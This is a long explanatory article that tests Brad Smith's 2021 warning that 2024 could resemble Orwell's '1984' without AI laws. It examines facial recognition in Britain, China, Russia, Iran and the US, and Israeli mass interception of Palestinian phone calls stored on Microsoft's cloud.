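# Brad Smith's 2021 warning that Orwell's "1984" could arrive by 2024 without AI laws

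## What Smith said, where the date came from and how to test it

In May 2021 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that life as George Orwell described it in the novel *1984* could arrive in 2024 if lawmakers did not protect the public from artificial intelligence. The novel, published in 1949, describes a state that watches its citizens through "telescreens", even at home. Smith was a lawyer who had joined Microsoft in 1993 and ran its legal and corporate affairs, and the company made facial recognition software. Because he named a year, people can now check his warning, but this is harder than it looks, mostly because of the words "if" and "could".

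### The interview of May 2021

Smith was speaking to the BBC's current-affairs programme *Panorama* for *Are You Scared Yet, Human?*, an hour-long film about the dangers of AI. BBC One showed it on Wednesday 26 May 2021. *Expect an Orwellian future if AI isn't kept in check* (Pappas, 2021) gives that date, and the Church Times' *TV review* of 4 June 2021 agrees, placing the broadcast on "Wednesday of last week". The European Commission had already proposed what became the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, on 21 April, five weeks before the broadcast (European Commission, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, 2021).

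The BBC's *Microsoft president*, the article that accompanied the film, quotes Smith. In his summary, the government in Orwell's novel could watch whatever anyone did and "hear everything that everyone said all the time". That had not happened in 1984, he said, "but if we're not careful that could come to pass in 2024". He also said that if "we don't enact the laws that will protect the public", the technology will race ahead and "it's going to be very difficult to catch up".

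The BBC's opening sentence combined these remarks into a warning that 2024 would resemble the novel if lawmakers failed to act. In the quotations, Smith said separately that this could happen by 2024 if people were not careful, and that without laws the technology would be hard to catch up with. *2024 Could Look Like "1984", Microsoft's President Warns* (Hale, 2021) printed the same remarks in the opposite order, with another sentence between them. The BBC's link is fair because Smith had made it himself in earlier speeches, but that makes those speeches the better guide to what he meant.

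In the sentence in between, which was about the present, Smith said there are parts of the world where "reality is, unfortunately, increasingly catching up" with Orwell's science fiction. He named no country, but the film left little doubt that he meant China, the subject of much of it. By one estimate, China has 54% of the world's 770 million CCTV cameras. The film also included an engineer's claim that police stations in Xinjiang had installed emotion-recognition cameras. RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021) carried the same claim. Pappas also quotes Smith as saying in the interview that a government that wants to "surveil everyone on a street", or see who turns up at a demonstration, can use AI to do so, and that some already do.

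### Where 2024 came from

Smith had been using the date for two and a half years. In November 2018 he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that people should settle the limits of facial recognition before they woke up to find that "the year 2024 looks like the book '1984'", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's president says we need to regulate facial recognition*. The same week, Biometric Update ran the headline *Microsoft President says 2024 could become 1984 without biometrics regulation*. Smith used the date twice more on 6 December 2018, in a blog post (Microsoft's *Facial recognition*) and in a speech at a Washington think tank (transcribed in Brookings' *Facial Recognition*, 2018). He used it again at the University of Sydney in early 2019, according to Computerworld.

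Neither the blog post nor the Brookings speech gives a calculation for 2024. The closest either comes is a line in the post about the risk of "waking up five years from now" to find that facial recognition had spread in harmful ways. Five years from December 2018 is December 2023, and 2024 is forty years after 1984. So the date was probably a rough estimate, rounded to the anniversary. Smith kept the same date as it got closer. The end of 2024 was six years away when he spoke at Brookings and about three and a half years away when *Panorama* aired.

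Smith's 2018 argument was about facial recognition alone. He said at Brookings that researchers had discussed the idea since the 1960s, but that four technologies had now come together. Cameras were nearly everywhere. There were large collections of face images, which a computer needs to put a name to a face. Machine learning could turn features such as the distance between the pupils or the edge of the jaw into something an algorithm could match. Cloud computing supplied the processing power and storage, so nobody had to buy the machines first. A camera by itself only records, but with the other three technologies a government can identify the person in the picture, link sightings across cameras, and so follow "anyone anywhere" or "everyone everywhere", at any hour or at all hours. Following everyone is mass surveillance, which means monitoring a whole population or crowd rather than people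 singled out on suspicion.

Every step of the argument in Smith's 2018 blog post concerns sight. The post mentions microphones only when describing the novel, and it doesn't explain how a government could also hear everything, a capability Smith added when he spoke to the BBC in 2021.

Smith also argued that laws were urgent. He compared facial recognition to a genie just leaving the bottle. He first told the Brookings audience that if society waited "it will be too late", then corrected himself to say it would be "far more difficult to bottle everything back up". His corrected claim was only that reversal would become harder, which is weaker than the metaphor suggests. He also expected competition to make things worse. A company that refuses a dangerous contract loses it to a less careful rival, so without a legal minimum the careful firms lose market share and the practice spreads anyway.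 He said Microsoft had turned down such contracts. In a later radio interview, which WKMS carried, he described one of the rejected customers, a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted the software in all its police cars.

To limit government surveillance, Smith proposed that police be allowed to use facial recognition for the "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces" only with a court order or in an emergency where someone faced imminent danger of death or serious injury. He left room for a few other narrow exceptions, such as finding missing people. He based the rule on *Carpenter v. United States*, a June 2018 ruling in which the US Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant for a person's phone location records. Smith reasoned that police should also need a judge's permission to track someone's movements by face. His remaining proposals (independent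 tests for bias, human review of important decisions, notices in shops) dealt with other harms.

### A seller asking for rules

Five days later the Washington State branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018). It agreed with Smith about the danger but thought his remedy "very permissive". It argued that police had often ignored similar emergency provisions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its stronger objection was that Smith's rule would restrict only the tracking of a particular person, so a government could comply while running face recognition on every street, with no suspicion of anybody. The ACLU wanted Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to support a federal moratorium. A month earlier, Futurism's *Microsoft President Warns Of “1984” Facial Recognition Future* had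 suggested more bluntly that Microsoft could simply stop making it.

The ACLU was right about the gap in Smith's rule, as his own example of a good use shows. He imagined police learning that a dangerous person had entered a stadium and using facial recognition to find them. To find that person, the cameras would have to examine the other faces in the stadium, and Smith's rule does not cover those people.

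Microsoft's lobbying gave critics another reason to be suspicious. A first bill in Washington State would have barred government use of the technology until it met certain conditions, including proof that it was equally accurate across race and gender. Computerworld reported that Microsoft pushed back against this bill and supported a much less restrictive one that resembled its own principles. Monique Mann, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, asked whether this was "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it.

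Smith addressed doubts about his motives at Brookings, before the ACLU published anything. He was answering people in Silicon Valley who assumed that Microsoft wanted regulation because it was losing. Microsoft sought law "not because we're behind, but because we are ahead", he said, citing a government test of 127 algorithms from 45 companies in which Microsoft's came out at or near the top. That answers the suspicion that a laggard wants to slow its rivals down, but not the ACLU's worry, because a market leader has good reason to like mild rules that make its product respectable. Smith more or less granted this when he said that public confidence would let companies go on innovating. The refused contracts are better evidence of good faith, although Smith himself is the source.

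A self-interested warning can still be true, so none of this counts against Smith's forecast. It does matter for the forecast's condition, the absence of AI laws, because a legislature could enact Smith's rule exactly and still allow the surveillance he described.

### From "could" to "will"

Few headline writers in 2021 kept the condition in Smith's warning. The Hill's *Microsoft president* did, with "may" and "without AI protections". The publicity for the Australian rebroadcast, in TV Tonight's *Four Corners* (2021), condensed Smith's remarks into one quotation but kept "if we're not careful". The BBC's own programme listing left out the condition and stated only that Smith "believes" the novel "could become reality by 2024".

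Other outlets also dropped or changed the hedge. ChannelNews' *Microsoft President Warns Of Orwellian Nightmare By 2024* has neither "if" nor "could" in its headline. The title of Dailymotion's video *Microsoft President* goes on to use the present tense, with AI "Making '1984' Reality". The Italian headline of Scenari Economici's *Nel 2024 avremo il “Grande fratello” del controllo AI. Parola di Microsoft* means that we *will* have Big Brother in 2024, on Microsoft's word. The Turkish daily Milliyet (2021) reported Smith as saying that AI would bring humanity to its knees. The Daily Wire's *George Orwell’s 1984 ‘Could Come To Pass In 2024’* kept the "could" but changed the condition to "If China Dominates AI War", which turns a call for legislation into a call to win a race. All five stories included the hedged version further down.

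Smith made a conditional forecast, a statement that something will or could happen if a stated condition holds, in this case the absence of protective laws. Such forecasts are hard to score, and "could" makes this one harder because it might mean a 5% chance or an 80% chance. Forecasters are usually scored by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If 2024 did not turn out like "1984", a 5% forecast would score 0.0025, which is excellent, while an 80% forecast would score 0.64, which is very poor.

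New laws would not refute Smith either, because he only predicted what would happen without them. He hoped for strong laws and no total surveillance, but we would also expect that outcome if the danger had never been serious. Two other outcomes would be more informative. If a country passed no laws and still avoided total surveillance, that would be some evidence against the danger. Total surveillance in a country that did pass laws would be evidence against the remedy, though a defender could still argue that Smith spoke of "the laws that will protect the public", and that laws which failed to protect anyone were the wrong ones.

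### What would count

It is also unclear where Smith expected this to happen. He may have meant only that some government somewhere would reach Orwell's level of surveillance. The film's attention to China fits that reading, but he said that reality was already catching up in such places. The warning would then largely describe 2021, and laws passed in Washington or Brussels would have done little about it.

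He may also have meant democracies that failed to legislate. At Brookings he put the question to "we in democratic societies", and he asked Congress, the states and even cities to act. This is the plainest reading of his statements that "we" must be careful and must enact laws, and the fairest one to hold him to. The broadest reading, that the whole world would resemble the novel by 2024, comes from the headlines and is the easiest to refute, but it is also the furthest from what Smith said.

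The verdict depends on the standard as well as the place. On 8 June 2024, the novel's 75th anniversary, a British campaign group announced in Big Brother Watch's *These five 1984 predictions came true* (2024) that Orwell had already been proved right five times over. Smith's summary of the book sets a much higher bar. It is higher even than the book's, since Orwell's characters do find ways to avoid the cameras, as Pappas points out, and it is other citizens who turn them in. Taken at its word, the summary gives four tests of surveillance, and the condition gives a fifth:

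- Seeing: could a government identify people by their faces and follow them from place to place?
- Hearing: could it get at what people said, in calls and messages as well as aloud?
- Everyone: did this reach a whole population or crowd, or only people whom the authorities had picked out?
- All the time: did it run continuously, or only at certain hours, in certain places or for particular operations?
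- Law in force: by the end of 2024, did a law that already applied, and not merely one awaiting its start date, restrain the practice? Smith's court-order rule is one measure of that. The ACLU's objection supplies a stricter one, which is whether the law also limited the scanning of people whom nobody suspected.

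## Cameras and face recognition in 2024: how much could governments see?

Smith's argument moved from filming people to identifying them, and then to linking sightings of each person. In 2024, many governments could film people on a huge scale, but fewer could identify the people in the footage. There is little evidence that any government, even China's, tracked a whole population with face recognition.

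### From a face to a name

Live facial recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist, the set of face images that the system looks for, as they pass a camera. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, sets out the steps. Software finds a face in the video and turns its features into a template, which is a list of numbers. It compares that template with the template of each face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. The police set a threshold, which is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some British systems. If a score is above the threshold, the software alerts officers near the camera, who decide whether to stop the person.

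The score only ranks how alike two faces are, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that they belong to the same person. If the police raise the threshold, the system misses more wanted people, and if they lower it, the system flags more strangers. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that in tests at the settings police use, the system had an 89% chance of spotting someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 images. A longer watchlist creates more chances of a false match because the software compares each passer-by with every image on it.

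At that worst rate, three million scans would produce 500 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, scanned slightly more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and only 10 of its 2,077 alerts were false, according to POST. Eight of the ten involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, though the Met said the sample was too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant. The 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. Police do not want to arrest everyone on a watchlist, because some are missing people and others are sex offenders whose court-imposed conditions the police want to check.

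The system therefore did well at finding a couple of thousand listed people in a crowd, but it did not identify the other three million people for the police.

Retrospective facial recognition compares an unknown face from a stored image or recording with a database of known faces. The image can come from CCTV, a phone, a video doorbell or social media. The Police National Database, which holds photographs taken on arrest, has more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The software lists the most similar faces, a trained operator checks them, and an investigator looks for other evidence. Pedestrians can see a police van and avoid it, but as Computer Weekly points out, police can run a retrospective search out of public view.

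According to the factsheet, the search finds the right person 99% of the time if that person is in the database. If the culprit is not in it, every face on the list belongs to somebody else. Police can then arrest the wrong person, as Wilding (2026) describes in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. They held him for ten hours before questioning him. The database had his photograph because police had arrested him by mistake in 2021 and kept the picture after releasing him without charge.

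### What it takes to follow someone

Neither kind of search shows where a person went next. To follow someone across a city, the police need cameras along the whole route and a way to search all the footage together. The software has to recognise the person again at each camera, including from behind or in bad light, when clothing or gait may be more useful than a face. The system must also store the time and place of each sighting. To be able to reconstruct anyone's movements later, the police have to store those details for everyone, because they do not know in advance whom they will want to trace.

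British live facial recognition in 2024 did almost the reverse. Police used a van that stood in one place for a limited time. The software deleted the biometric data of anyone it did not match, so a passer-by who was not on the watchlist left no trail in the system. The police destroyed the watchlist after the operation.

Police can also trace a person's movements through ordinary CCTV recordings. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives the example of police searching hundreds of hours of footage from a high street for a jacket of a particular colour and style, to work out the route of a man wanted for a violent offence. The search doesn't rely on his face, but it covers only one suspect on one street, after the event.

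### Britain in numbers

Published figures show that British police were far from watching everyone. Wilding and Boffey report in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* that police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice the 2023 total. POST gives 4.6 million. Police sent out facial recognition vans at least 256 times, up from 63 the year before. Searches of the Police National Database rose from 138,720 to 252,798.

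England and Wales have about 62 million people, so if the police had spread the 4.7 million scans evenly, they would have scanned each person about once every 13 years at that rate. The police scanned an average of about 13,000 faces a day and sent out an average of less than one van a day across England and Wales.

Scans also outnumber the people scanned, because a commuter who passes a van in the morning and again in the evening counts twice. Big Brother Watch (2025) missed this when it said that cameras had scanned "over 3 million people" in London in a year. The true number is lower but unknown. Even if every scan in 2024 had been of a different resident, more than nine in ten residents would not have been scanned that year.

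These averages hide a lot of variation. Wilding and Boffey could name only eight of the UK's 48 police forces as having used the technology, so people on certain London high streets passed the cameras much more often than people in most other towns. Each van also carried out mass surveillance, though only in one place and for a few hours, because it scanned everyone in front of it without any grounds to suspect them.

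Police aim retrospective searches at suspects, and ran about 690 a day in 2024. By Wilding's figures, there were 3,360 in the whole of 2014. The database, however, includes millions of pictures, unlawfully kept by police, of people who were never charged or convicted. Police also ran more than a thousand searches in two years of the passport database, which POST says has images of more than 45 million people, about two-thirds of the UK population. The British state already had the passport photographs it would need to put a name to most faces, but it seldom searched them.

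Use has grown quickly since. Wilding counts 8.6 million live scans in 2025, or one for every seven people. London alone had 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch's *England*. The Metropolitan Police announced 540 arrests using the technology in 2024, and by May 2026 the total since the start of 2024 was around 2,500, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Statewatch's figure of 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026 is hard to believe, because the government's factsheet gives just over 1,300 for the period to September 2025, which leaves more than a thousand of the Reuters total for the following eight months.

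Police are also starting to use fixed cameras. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), which also reports that the Met planned similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. Results vary a good deal by place. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a trial at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to one false match and no arrests.

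Two other developments, both after 2024, are closer to what Smith feared. In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. Hammersmith and Fulham, a west London council, approved plans to run facial recognition on parts of its CCTV network, which could let the council follow a person from one camera to the next.

### China

China is the strongest candidate for Smith's forecast, but the figure people quote most often is weak evidence. The BBC took its estimate that China has 54% of the world's CCTV cameras from Comparitech, a consumer technology website. The numbers appear to go back to a 2019 estimate by IHS Markit, a market research company. They imply about 416 million cameras in China, or one for every three or four people. But the estimate was five years old by 2024. It also includes cameras in shops and blocks of flats, and it doesn't measure how many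 cameras send pictures to the police or have software that can recognise a face.

Better evidence comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic minority. Police there use a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch told *Panorama* that it collected data on dozens of kinds of lawful behaviour, such as leaving home by the back door or putting petrol in someone else's car, and flagged people as suspicious. The authorities also put QR codes outside homes to show who was supposed to be there. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that the platform tracked people through their phones, identity cards and vehicles.

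Phones provided much of the surveillance that would otherwise have required a camera network. Darren Byler of the University of Colorado told the programme, as RNZ reported, that most Uyghurs had to install a government app that collected their contacts and text messages. The police could detain anyone who went out without a phone. A phone that people must carry can still track them after they leave a camera's view. For Uyghurs, surveillance came close to "everyone, all the time", and facial recognition was only one part of it.

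The engineer, who stayed anonymous, told *Panorama* that police had tested emotion recognition software, which tries to read a person's state of mind from the face, on Uyghur detainees. He said officers locked the detainee into a chair by the wrists and ankles, with the camera three metres away. According to him, the software analysed small changes in expression and skin pores and drew a pie chart, with red for a negative or anxious state. He showed the BBC five photographs of detainees on whom he said police had tested it.

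This evidence comes from one unnamed source about an unnamed company, and it doesn't show how widely the police used the system or whether it worked. A large 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what a person feels. If the engineer was telling the truth, this was a cruel experiment on prisoners, but the police already knew who was in the chair, so it did not help the state find or follow anyone.

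The Chinese embassy in London did not answer questions about the software, but said that Xinjiang "fully guaranteed" the rights of all ethnic groups. It denied a separate claim by the research group IPVM that Chinese companies had designed facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs. Lan Xue, who chaired China's national committee on AI governance, said he did not know of the patents that IPVM cited. He added that the Xinjiang government had a duty to protect people there, and that if it used technology for this, "that's quite understandable". A spokesman for the regional government defended its wider programme in similar terms in May 2021, saying re-education was needed to "remove extremist thoughts", according to UTS's *Turning ghosts into humans*.

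Outside Xinjiang, the evidence is mostly about individuals. Hu Liu, an investigative journalist in Chongqing, told *Panorama* that a camera filmed him as soon as he stepped into the lift at home and that his taxi company told the government about his journeys. He also said that officials had contacted him soon after he met friends to warn him against seeing them. His account shows that the authorities could follow a person who interested them, but not that they also followed his neighbours. IPVM also found a document suggesting that Huawei was developing a "One Person, One File" system to gather each person's information, political activities and relationships in one place. Such a system would let the authorities link separate sightings of a person to track them. Huawei did not address the document specifically, and the embassy said it knew of no such programme.

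There is less evidence for 2024. In August, the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised in Xinjiang were still in place, so the platform was probably still running. Schneier (2025), in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, quotes a summary of *The Party's AI*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study of how China's use of AI changed between 2023 and 2025. It focuses on censorship, online information control, criminal justice and Chinese companies abroad. None of these sources gives the share of China's people whom the police could identify by face in 2024, or how often they did.

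### Does it stop protest?

Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese police purchases in *AI-tocracy*. They compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events in news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

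It is harder to find out whether the purchases then reduced protest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. To avoid this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They found that when the weather favoured protest, less unrest followed in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas that had bought little.

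This evidence is good but indirect, and the researchers say they could not estimate the effect directly. Protests that censors suppress don't appear in news reports, so if the areas that bought most also censored most, protest would seem to have fallen further than it did. If the result is right, though, a government can discourage protest long before it can watch everyone, because people only have to believe that the police might recognise them.

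### Moscow, Iran and the United States

A case in Moscow shows how police can combine retrospective and live searches. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service, and used facial recognition to identify him. A week later they arrested him in the metro. He said officers told him the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023) the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It accepted that police had used facial recognition, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so fast. By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction.

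Moscow's metro cameras filmed every passenger every day, so the city was much closer to continuous coverage than London. In March 2023, a Reuters investigation of more than 2,000 court cases found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. As in London, police were looking for people on a list, but Moscow's list included people whose only offence was to protest.

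Iran's government was looking for women without the compulsory headscarf, so any woman in public could be a target. Police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify these women, and began a new enforcement campaign a year later. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had flown drones over public places in Tehran and southern Iran, and had installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university in early 2024. Much of the enforcement used simpler tools. Through an app called Nazer, police and approved members of the public could report a car's number plate, and the owner would get a warning by text message, though the plate didn't show who had been in the car. The mission found evidence of enforcement at particular gates, roads and districts, and much of it depended on people informing on each other.

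American federal agencies mostly searched for the faces of people in investigations. In September 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on seven law enforcement agencies that had used commercial face-search services between October 2019 and March 2022. They ran about 60,000 searches before they required any training. That is around 66 a day, roughly a tenth of the British rate in 2024, but the figure excludes state and local police and the FBI's own database. One of the services, Clearview AI, searched billions of photographs that it had copied from the internet, so an agent could look for people who had never been arrested or applied for a passport. The federal government checked the faces of people who weren't under suspicion mainly at the border, where officers compared travellers with their passport or visa photographs.

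## Phone calls and messages in 2024: how much could governments hear?

In his 2018 argument, Smith explained how a government could watch everyone, but not how it could listen to them. In the clearest example of mass listening in 2024, Israel's military was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on the servers of Smith's own company, Microsoft, according to journalists who investigated it.

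### From a recording to a suspect

Bulk interception means collecting the calls or messages of many people at once, without suspecting them individually. Governments could do this long before they could make much use of the recordings. In March 2014 the Washington Post reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was recording every phone call in one foreign country and keeping the recordings for 30 days. Its analysts listened to fewer than one call in a hundred. Listening to an hour of speech takes about an hour, and the listener has to know the language.

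AI removes much of this limit by turning speech into text, which a computer can search in moments. The work has six steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Intercept. The agency copies the call, usually from the phone network. Networks encrypt an ordinary mobile call only between the phone and the mast, so whoever controls the network can listen. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt calls and messages all the way from one phone to the other, and an agency that wants those usually has to break into one of the phones. If people talk with no device nearby, there is nothing to copy.
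2. Store. Audio takes up far more space than text, and an agency that runs out of room has to choose whose calls to keep.
3. Transcribe. Software writes down the words. Background noise, bad lines and regional dialects all cause errors.
4. Translate. Any mistake in the transcript carries over, and the translation adds its own.
5. Search or rank. The software looks for certain words or gives each conversation a score. It can miss a code word or take a joke seriously.
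6. Human use. An officer reads the result and decides what to do, often without playing the recording.

### Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers

The Israeli case concerns Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency comparable to the NSA. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of it in August 2025. They used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

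Israel controls the Palestinian phone infrastructure, so intercepting calls was easier than storing them. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. In 2022 it began using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which let it store the calls of millions. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that the unit typically kept them for about a month and could keep them longer. Officers no longer had to choose their targets in advance, because they could play back what a person had said before anyone suspected them.

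Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024, was behind the project. In 2015, young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings and other attacks. An officer who served under Sariel described his response to the attacks as "tracking everyone, all the time", which is very close to Smith's summary of Orwell. One system from that period, "noisy message", was still in use in 2025. It scanned all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave each a risk rating based on suspicious words.

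The unit's slogan for the Azure project, "a million calls an hour", described an ambition. That rate would be 24 million calls a day, or about five for each of the roughly five million people in the West Bank and Gaza. The sources described the actual volume only as "millions" of calls a day.

The leaked files suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, which the Guardian converts to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. A later Guardian article, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, puts the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same conversion rate, that is about 139 million hours, or 28 hours for every Palestinian in the two territories. Listening to all of it would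 take nearly 70,000 people a year of full-time work.

These figures are rough. The conversion assumes 128 kilobits per second, which is more suited to music. At the 64 kilobits per second of a traditional phone line, the archive would hold twice as many hours. Even 28 hours per person is too much for one month, since it would mean nearly an hour of recorded calls a day. The archive probably included older calls or other kinds of data.

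Three sources from the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One said that before bombing someone in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. Sources also said colleagues had used the archive to blackmail people in the West Bank, detain them or justify killing them after the fact. One said the archive was where the army would "find the excuse" to arrest someone when it lacked a good enough reason.

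Several sources also said the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, but it did not prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed nearly 1,200 people.

### What the software understood

The Associated Press had found evidence of the later steps six months earlier. An Israeli intelligence officer told its reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). He could then search the text for, say, two people giving each other directions, and compare the result with the military's own targeting systems to find a location. Internal Microsoft data showed that in March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI tools almost 200 times as much as in the week before the October attack. The data also showed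 heavy use of transcription and translation, but not how much of the military's total use was for intercepted calls.

Another officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, which an Arabic speaker was supposed to check. OpenAI has acknowledged that transcripts from Whisper, its speech-to-text model, can include words that nobody said, including violent ones. It is unclear whether the military used Whisper, but any system with that fault could produce a transcript containing a threat that nobody made. If software wrongly flagged only one call in a thousand, a million calls an hour would produce 24,000 false flags a day.

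Dialect was a particular problem because language models of the time handled the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not the Arabic that Palestinians speak at home. Unit 8200 therefore began to build its own large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as described in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. It trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, many of them from intercepted conversations. A call telling someone to come outside is useless as intelligence, but one source called it "gold" for training because so little spoken Arabic is available online.

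The aim was to let officers ask questions instead of searching for keywords. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said an officer could use such a model to find out whether two people had ever met. He also warned that its answers often make no sense. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether anyone had used it in operations.

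Smaller models were already transcribing, translating and searching, and one flagged Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking". Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results in Hebrew and choose whom to arrest. One source said that a commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". The army could hold Palestinians for six months at a time without charge, and several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough. Even an unreliable model can help to control people under those rules, because the army can detain them without proving that the model was right.

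Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes Israel's surveillance of "the entire Palestinian population" as well documented. The evidence supports something close to that for ordinary mobile calls and texts in the West Bank in 2024, but not surveillance of "everything that everyone said". The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the reports about Microsoft mainly concerned open phone lines, not closed systems that Israel had to break into. In Gaza, Israel's destruction of the phone network had reduced the number of calls. Neither investigation described a way to record all face-to-face conversations.

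### What Microsoft confirmed

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to do a second review.

Smith announced the result to employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, specifically that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. It had therefore disabled some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote that Microsoft does "not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians".

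This confirmed less than many headlines implied. Microsoft did not open its customer's files, citing customers' right to privacy, and examined only its own accounts, documents and emails. It therefore did not confirm how many calls the military had stored, or that the files contained calls. It said nothing to support the reports of airstrikes and blackmail, and Smith did not name the unit. Microsoft also denied that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had backed the surveillance project when he met Sariel in 2021. It said he had attended for ten minutes, although according to the company's own record he called the partnership "so critical". Still, companies rarely cut off services to a defence ministry because of a rumour alone, and the cancellation is the best corroboration the journalists have.

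After the August reports, the Israeli military sent +972 Magazine a statement denying that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data. That is hard to reconcile with what Smith announced seven weeks later. An Israeli security official then said the loss of service had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. But the business newspaper Globes argued in *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* that losing the ability to store calls could harm Israel's security.

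The official was probably nearer the truth, because the unit seems to have kept its recordings. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first reports and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that cloud companies can now restrain state surveillance where courts tend to defer to the government. Microsoft showed that it could cut off a customer. But it acted only after reporters told it what its customer was doing, and Smith thanked them for information the company could not have obtained itself.

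Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change the findings. The company promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances abroad, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. It still sells Azure and AI services, including translation, to the ministry.

A month earlier, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office was leaving after an internal investigation. It also reported estimates that defence computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, whose contracts were thought to give the government more freedom. Smith had warned in 2018 that careful companies would lose business this way.

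### Messages in China

The Chinese government has less need to intercept messages, because the companies that carry them must help to police them. WeChat, the country's main messaging app, has more than a billion users and no end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can read their messages. In 2020 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent files between accounts registered outside China. It found that Tencent analysed them and used the results to block the same files for users in China.

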